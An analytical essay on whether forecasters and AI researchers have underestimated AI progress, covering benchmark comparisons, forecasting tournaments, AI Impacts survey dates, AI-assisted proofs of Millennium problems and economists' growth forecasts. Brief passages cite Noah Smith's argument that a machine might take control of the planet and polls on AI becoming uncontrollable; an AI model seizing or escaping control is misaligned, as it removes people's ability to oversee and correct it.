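When results are uneven, people can keep whatever opinion they started with. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's score came from a run with OpenAI's memory management, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage used the misleading comparison. A sceptic could mislead in the other direction by quoting only the 17.5% that Astra scored at low effort.

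In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith argues that present AI is already superintelligent because it combines roughly human language and pattern recognition with a computer's speed and memory. It can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which no person can do. He accepts that people are still better at some things, and thinks machines may never be much better than thoughtful people at recommending films or deciding where to get lunch. Such a system would not meet definitions of superintelligence that require a lead in virtually every domain. Smith replies that people took over the planet despite having worse working memory than chimpanzees, so a machine might not need to be better at everything to take control. That argument is about power, and it could be right even if he uses the word "superintelligence" too loosely.

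Someone who gives most weight to the failures can conclude that the same systems are nowhere near human intelligence. When a future machine is described as better than everyone at everything, an enthusiast may imagine today's model proving more theorems, and a sceptic may imagine one that still gets lost in a puzzle game, but neither fits that description.

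## Have forecasters expected too little?

Old forecasts are a better test than commentary of whether informed people expect too little of machines, because forecasters have to commit to a number before the results are in, while commentators can choose which score to quote afterwards. In the past few years most forecasters have expected too little, at least on test scores, mathematics and company revenue. They judged the wider economy more accurately, and earlier generations of AI researchers expected far too much.

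### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved others' forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

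By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of these were about language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

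| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models led to all four, and anyone who misjudged how fast the models would improve was likely to miss every one.

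The Olympiad question may also make the forecasters look worse than they were. They were predicting the year AI would first win a gold medal, so the question could be scored this early only if AI had already won one. If AI had progressed more slowly than they expected, the question would still be open and nobody could yet count their forecasts as overestimates. Excluding the question raises the averages to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, which are still low.

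The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters only on certain topics. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Forecasters usually do well on geopolitical questions by expecting little change, and this habit may have hurt the superforecasters on AI. The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the tournament gives little guidance on whose expectations about superintelligence to trust.

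### Forecasts since 2025

Newer forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the panel's forecasts and his own with 18 months of events. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that other people expected too little progress, but he finds that his own forecasts made the same mistake.

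One of the measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures systems' time horizons.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
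| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

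Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most of the panel's, so a typical panellist missed by even more. The revenue figures are useful because they reflect customers' decisions that the product was worth paying for, rather than scores on a test that AI researchers designed.

The timing of Todd's comparison makes underestimates easier to find, though. He published it in October 2026, and several of the forecasts are for the end of the year. Events may already have shown that a forecast was too low, but we can't tell that one was too high until the year is over, so the whole set can't be scored fairly until January. Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and thinks that this may prove too optimistic.

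Another group forecast a single year of progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI called their forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, fairly close, but later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which left the median forecast of 60% more than 12 points too low. None of the misses the report describes was a large overestimate, but several forecasts were accurate enough to show that informed people don't always greatly underestimate progress.

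### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The most striking miss is in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, inviting 19,874 and analysing 1,580 replies, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Todd reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

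OpenAI claimed another on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The proposed example is a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up, reaching infinite velocity in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached the solution after 88 hours.

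OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean can check that every step follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the final statement is the one they wanted to prove. Lean's check also applies to the accompanying paper only if the paper contains the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

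Mathematicians also dispute the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released AI-assisted work on related equations a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). OpenAI denies that it had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because the agents found it partly by following a human plan.

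The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on 20 November, has passed stronger checks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's central checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

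How wrong the 2054 forecast was depends on what counts as AI solving a problem. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose which lines of attack to pursue, so a strict judge might call the Riemann proof a collaboration. But he says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand all of the argument. A strict judge might also wait for the Clay Institute to recognise a proof, which requires publication, a delay of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Todd probably means this kind of recognition when he writes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. Even if the institute first recognised one of these proofs in 2030, the median forecast would have been 24 years too late.

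OpenAI has claimed more than anyone outside the company can check. In October it said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a firm mathematical foundation, which is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has so far withheld the 1,147-page proof. It has published 722 other manuscripts, which it says solve or make significant progress on hundreds of open problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and Lean has checked many but not all of the proofs. Although a list of successes from so many attempts doesn't show how reliable the model is on a given problem, it does make it unlikely that the famous proofs were a fluke.

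A median of 2054 still allows for an earlier solution. A researcher who gave a solution the same chance every year, and a 50% chance within 30 years, would put it at about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. LEAP's members were more optimistic in 2025, but still not optimistic enough. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Spread evenly over 15 years, those figures come to about 10% and 2% a year.

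Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

### Why people underestimate doubling

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps multiplying, could explain some of these misses. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria described it in 1975 in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value some years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000 five years after the last figure. Someone who instead adds the latest increase, 93, each year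 would estimate 613.

In some versions of the task, two thirds of the subjects gave answers less than a tenth of the correct value. They did no better after the researchers explained exponential growth to them. People who dealt with growth in their daily work made the same mistake.

The bias matters for AI because several measures of progress have grown by doubling. Suppose a system has a time horizon of one hour, which doubles every four months. Over two years it grows to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 hours. Someone who sees the first gain of one hour and expects the same gain every four months will predict only 7 hours. After eight months that forecast is just one hour too low, so the mistake is easy to miss at first.

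The experiments tested intuitive guesses, but professional forecasters can use spreadsheets. They may understand doubling and still not know how long each doubling will take. Todd says this was a large part of his problem. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

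Uncertainty about the trend can greatly lower a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the one-hour horizon could double every eight months or every four. After two years it would be 8 hours on the slow trend and 64 on the fast one, so a forecast halfway between them, counted in doublings, would be about 23 hours. If the fast trend continues, that forecast is too low by a factor of almost three, even though the forecaster understood exponential growth. On the slow trend it would be too high by the same factor.

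Todd also made an error closer to the bias. He didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a similar result. With a steepness of 0.1, going from 2% to 4% takes about seven points of capability and going from 10% to 20% takes about eight, but going from 10% to 12% takes only two. If a forecaster sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two percentage points at a time, their forecasts will soon be far too low. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

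### Forecasts that were too high

The tournament's participants overestimated green technology, which counts against the view that people generally underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were about 32 and 60 times the actual amount. As ratios, these errors are larger than most in Todd's comparison.

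Simple rules did as well as the human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tested one rule that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend, and individual participants beat neither. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited both rules. The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result.

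The economy has also changed less than test scores have. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. An analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked these results.

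According to Todd, company leaders are the main group that has been too optimistic about recent AI progress. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. That error is small over six months, but at the same ratio, an event promised in three years could take nine. Todd also says events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project. But the scenario had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

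On Metaculus, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI has moved later in recent years, even as systems improved. The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some of the conditions are awkward, such as a limit on how many past exams the system may have seen in training. A later date may therefore reflect doubts about whether anyone will run the tests, as well as doubts about the technology.

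The AI pioneers made much larger errors. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That same year, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. All three men readily imagined capable machines, but they expected them too soon.

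Experts surveyed in 2016 did better. AI Impacts' first survey asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened. By then AI could write school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or play the video game *Angry Birds* well enough to meet the survey's conditions. The article judged the forecasts as a whole "just right". The large underestimates are therefore fairly recent, and may turn out to be limited to one period of unusually fast progress.

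### Imagination, caution and the choice of questions

Forecasts test imagination less directly than they seem to. The Olympiad question named the contest and the medal, so participants didn't have to think of the outcome, only judge when it would happen. Todd could picture an AI solving a Millennium problem well enough to give it a 7% chance. He had a reasoned theory that finding new ideas might be much harder for a machine than solving difficult problems with known answers, though it seems to have been wrong. Marcus's phrase "pure fantasy" better fits the habit of treating unfamiliar events as impossible, but it doesn't show how he reached his opinion.

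Caution about trends fits the recent misses better. It would lead forecasters to give too little weight to a new, faster rate of progress, then catch up once it had lasted a while. Todd describes doing this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found that, over the nine months to spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters also came to expect a greater impact from AI.

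The AI Impacts surveys show a longer series of revisions. They report the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers depend heavily on the question's wording, but the surveys have used this definition since 2016.

| Survey | Year of 50% chance | Years away |
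|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If forecasts were unbiased, new evidence would move them later about as often as earlier. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which suggests that researchers were underestimating progress. But three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, and the two large moves came after ChatGPT, so both may be reactions to the same surprise. The surveys also reached different people each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, well over a thousand more than were analysed in 2024.

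The choice of respondents could bias the dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, AI researchers in general expected even slower progress than the survey suggests. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. Those people know about unreleased models, and their answers might have made the dates earlier.

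The choice of questions also affects the forecasting record. Organisers like benchmarks because a score settles the question, and developers work hard to raise those scores. The record therefore contains many tasks where progress was likely to be fast, and few like comforting a patient or running a small business, which nobody knows how to score. Consistent with this, Open Philanthropy's analyst found that benchmark scores rose faster than people predicted, while several broader indicators rose more slowly.

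The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. The Clay Institute picked its problems in 2000, before anyone thought of using them to test language models, and mathematicians had failed for decades to solve them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that AI systems matched the best school pupils in mid-2025 and that AI, alone or with people, has solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. People still remember forecasts somewhat selectively, since the survey's mathematics forecast became famous for being so wrong.

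Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's job. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that it is only a tool and a proxy for understanding, according to The Straits Times. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft by two mathematicians for discussion among their Dutch colleagues, accepts that AI has helped to resolve both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and argues that people should now concentrate on explaining results and judging their value (Brune and van Erven, 2026). The survey's respondents were wrong about when AI would find a proof, but nobody has tested their expectations about when it would be better than mathematicians at the rest of the job.

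Forecasters who have raised their expectations may still picture something well short of superintelligence. LEAP's median expert in 2025 expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A technology can have such a large effect without being better than people at thinking, as electricity and cars did in the twentieth century. The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

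## What people picture when asked about machines better at everything

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do the same for every job by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Either the researchers understood the two questions to be about different things, or they would have changed at least one of the dates if they had thought it through.

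### Two wordings of nearly the same question

Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive in their question about tasks, and asked about "full automation of labor" in their question about jobs. They defined full automation of labor as the point when engineers could build machines that do any job better and at lower cost than people. In both questions, they told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

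Grace and colleagues put different questions to different random groups, so the gap doesn't show that any one person held both views. They received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. Some respondents named the years when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and reported the year when the average reached 50%.

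The gap has appeared in every round. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which covered that survey when AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved a year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. If both questions measured the same belief, the dates should have moved together. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for tasks as 2059 and changed it after cleaning the data.)

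The exact year 2116 is unreliable because it is 93 years after the survey, and many respondents gave no estimate for anything beyond 50 years, so a fitted curve was used to fill in the rest. But the gap between tasks and occupations also appears much closer to the present, with the chance reaching 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations. Counting from 2023, the occupation date is about three and a half times as far away as the task date at 10%, and almost four times at 50%.

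A different mismatch suggests that respondents didn't think of the hardest tasks when they read "every task". In 2023 they expected machines to do every task in 24 years, but to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and about 2054. These forecasts are consistent only if respondents took "every task" to exclude tasks that people haven't managed either.

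### Why the dates might differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They consider several explanations, and the survey's other results support some more than others.

Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a collapse might have given later dates for occupations. But they would have to think such a disaster very likely for this fear to add 69 years.

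When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health practitioners with 56. Although some health practitioners work with their hands, the list as a whole counts against another possible explanation, that people pictured physical work when they read about occupations and office work when they read about tasks. If they had, they should have expected manual jobs to be automated last.

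Another possibility is that people ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace everyone. Even specialists read the question this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the occupation forecast "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question's wording explicitly excludes deployment. Survey respondents working through a long list of questions could easily have made the same mistake.

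The order of the questions is the explanation most directly related to imagination. Before the occupation group gave a date for all jobs, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would take longer than most to automate. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's day has specific difficulties in mind, whereas someone who reads only "every task" may extend a general trend.

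If this is right, picturing the claim in detail made researchers more sceptical of it. That counts against the assumption that people doubt superintelligence because they haven't imagined it vividly enough. The later date isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because research on judgements of possibility suggests that people who look for obstacles tend to find them.

The writer thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the respondents are "choosing not to think about this too hard". He asks whether they expect people to have AI that does everything better than humans and then leave it largely unused for generations, even though it would also be doing the AI research.

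The same respondents also estimated what would happen after HLMI. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. This is the survey's closest question to one about superintelligence. The second estimate leaves a 40% chance that machines could outperform everyone at everything, including designing machines, for thirty years without getting far ahead. Respondents might have good reasons for that estimate, such as doubts about how far machines can surpass humans, but they weren't asked to explain their answers.

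AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that journalists and others have reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date. It proposes combining them into a single estimate, which would prevent people from choosing the date they prefer but would also hide the disagreement between the two answers.

### The dispute over three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, avoids the words "every task" by describing AI in 2030 in three scenarios. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, use the same approach and summarise the scenarios as follows:

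- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

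Critics objected that even the slowest option, "slow", describes considerable progress. People who expected AI to stall had to choose it, so they appeared to predict progress they didn't expect. The range of options may also have led undecided people to think the middle one was the sensible choice.

Defenders replied that the question asks which scenario matches best, so "slow" also covers anything below it. They added that respondents gave the slow scenario only a modest share of their forecasts, which would be odd if most thought it too ambitious. Critics answered that the results can't show the options had no influence, because the options may have affected those results. If nearly everyone had picked "slow", a defender could just as easily have said that the wording hadn't swayed respondents.

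The critics are right about the logic, but they haven't shown that the effect was large. The institute could find out by giving half the panel a fourth option for slower progress.

A second criticism led the institute to correct its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but the report at first presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

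Expecting 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario is different from giving it a 23% chance of winning the vote. Suppose one expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be slightly below the rapid scenario, so that 23% of panellists will call it rapid and the rest moderate. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough that every panellist would call rapid, and that otherwise none would. Both answer 23%, but the first is sure that rapid won't win the vote, while the second thinks it has a 23% chance.

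### Worry about AI in opinion polls

Many people tell pollsters that they expect something terrible from AI. We might expect less worry if people accepted that AI would surpass them without picturing it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In it, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for people to control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

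People who give these answers still live ordinary lives, which SmarterArticles takes as a sign that the belief has little effect on them. That may be true, but carrying on as normal is weak evidence for it, because one person giving up chatbots doesn't make humanity any safer. In a clearer case, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. He has plainly thought about the claim, but he still works there and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk.

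The answers are also hard to interpret because "somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, twice the 2023 figure. A researcher with that estimate might choose "somewhat likely" in a poll because 10% is alarming, or "not very likely" because it is well below half.

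Even numerical answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of AI destroying humanity. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those given the other version of the question. If people had a settled picture of the danger, a few examples wouldn't change their answers that much.

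None of these polls measures whether people picture a superintelligence. A respondent who expects AI to destroy humanity could be imagining a government connecting a mediocre system to nuclear weapons. To find out, pollsters would have to ask what kind of AI people had in mind.

Defining superintelligence helps less than one might hope. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and defined it as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9% said it already exists, while 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years. In this small sample, 5.9% is only about six people. They may have taken "a wide range" to mean mathematics, programming and a few other subjects, while other respondents may have taken it to mean nearly everything.

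### Growth forecasts on the assumption of rapid progress

Karger and colleagues come closer to showing what people picture, because they asked respondents to assume very capable AI and then describe the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

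The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and they include an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in US output, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario arrives by 2030.

| Group | 2025–29, no assumption | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, no assumption | 2045–49, rapid AI |
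|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The later period is more informative because the assumed machines would have existed for at least fifteen years by then. The economists' 3.5% is below the average for the American boom of 1951 to 1973, which was about 4%. At 3.5% the economy doubles in 20 years, and at 2.5% it takes 28. Some writers on AI consider growth of around 30% a year possible, which would double the economy in less than three years, but no group's median was close to that.

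The other forecasts show that many respondents pictured a fairly ordinary world. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents, but economists still expected business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same share as in 2025. They expected unemployment of 6%. Superforecasters thought that people would use generative AI in only 33% of working hours. Economists did predict a large fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62% to 55%, and attributed roughly half of it to AI.

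The economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also cited shortages of energy, chips and data centres, an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration. Some thought that mass unemployment or unrest caused by AI could reduce growth.

These medians leave out a good deal of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the later period would be above 7% and a 10% chance that it would be below 1%. For growth to 2030, Karger and colleagues attributed 0.3% of the variation in economists' forecasts to disagreement about how capable AI would become, 16.1% to disagreement about its effects at a given level of capability, and nearly all the rest to each forecaster's own uncertainty.

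Part of that 16.1% could come from people imagining different machines. Two economists may both accept the rapid scenario while one pictures brilliant software with clumsy robots and the other pictures robots as capable as the software. The written answers suggest that those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower in robotics. Karger and colleagues therefore doubt that these departures affected the results much.

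They are more concerned that the survey prominently displayed historical data, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth. The sample is also small and self-selected, because only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

The rapid scenario is well short of superintelligence. AI that surpasses people in most tasks need not be far ahead of the best person in any of them. The forecasts therefore don't show what economists would expect from a system far ahead in practically everything.

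### Unexamined words or expected bottlenecks

Respondents to these surveys may accept a statement about very capable machines and then ignore it when they make forecasts. Or they may understand the statement but expect slow adoption, scarce resources or physical limits to keep the machines' effects small.

The second reading explains the economists' forecasts better, because they named specific bottlenecks, and similar ones slowed earlier technologies. Their written reasons aren't proof, since a person can choose a familiar growth rate first and find reasons for it afterwards. Both readings can explain why LEAP's members, who gave the rapid scenario a higher chance in February 2026 than Karger's respondents had, made almost the same economic forecasts.

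A small piece of evidence supports the first reading. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance and thinks growth in it would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 percentage points. Her overall forecast must then have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, even if she is certain what would happen otherwise, because its variance includes half the variance of the rapid scenario (√(0.5 × 3²) ≈ 2.1). If her overall forecast has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, she hasn't carried her view of rapid progress into it. Karger and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question. Superforecasters generally had fewer and the public had more. Some of the inconsistencies may come from the curves the researchers fitted, not from people's beliefs.

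Bottlenecks explain the 69 years between tasks and occupations less well. Slow adoption is irrelevant to both dates if respondents followed the instructions, and 69 years is very long even if they included it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates that personal computers were invaluable in most jobs about 20 years before they were used in them. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of it. "Every occupation" is a stricter standard than half of knowledge work, and the last few jobs could take decades, so his estimate accounts for only part of the 69 years.

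Each reading probably fits some people, and both may fit the same person answering different questions. An economist who has spent years studying how technologies spread has a reason to forecast 3.5%, while a member of the public who writes 4.5% may have just added a little to the growth rate shown on the screen.

### Questions that could tell the readings apart

Researchers could ask the same people both AI Impacts questions and then point out that their two dates differ. People who hadn't thought about how the questions are connected should then change one of their dates, while those who see a real difference between tasks and jobs should be able to explain it and keep both.

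They could also test whether the examples caused the gap by asking half of the people who answer the question about tasks to first consider the truck driver, the surgeon, the salesperson and the AI researcher. If that half gave a date for every task several decades later than the other half did, the examples would account for much of the gap. If the two dates were close, the cause would have to be something else, such as people reading "occupation" as a question about adoption.

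Researchers could test the economists' forecasts by removing the bottlenecks one at a time. They could ask the economists to assume rapid AI progress, then that most firms have also adopted AI, and finally that energy and chips are plentiful too. If bottlenecks explain the forecasts, the predicted growth rate should rise at each step. If it stays near 3.5%, the economists should be able to say what is still holding growth down. Those who can't probably didn't use what they were asked to assume.

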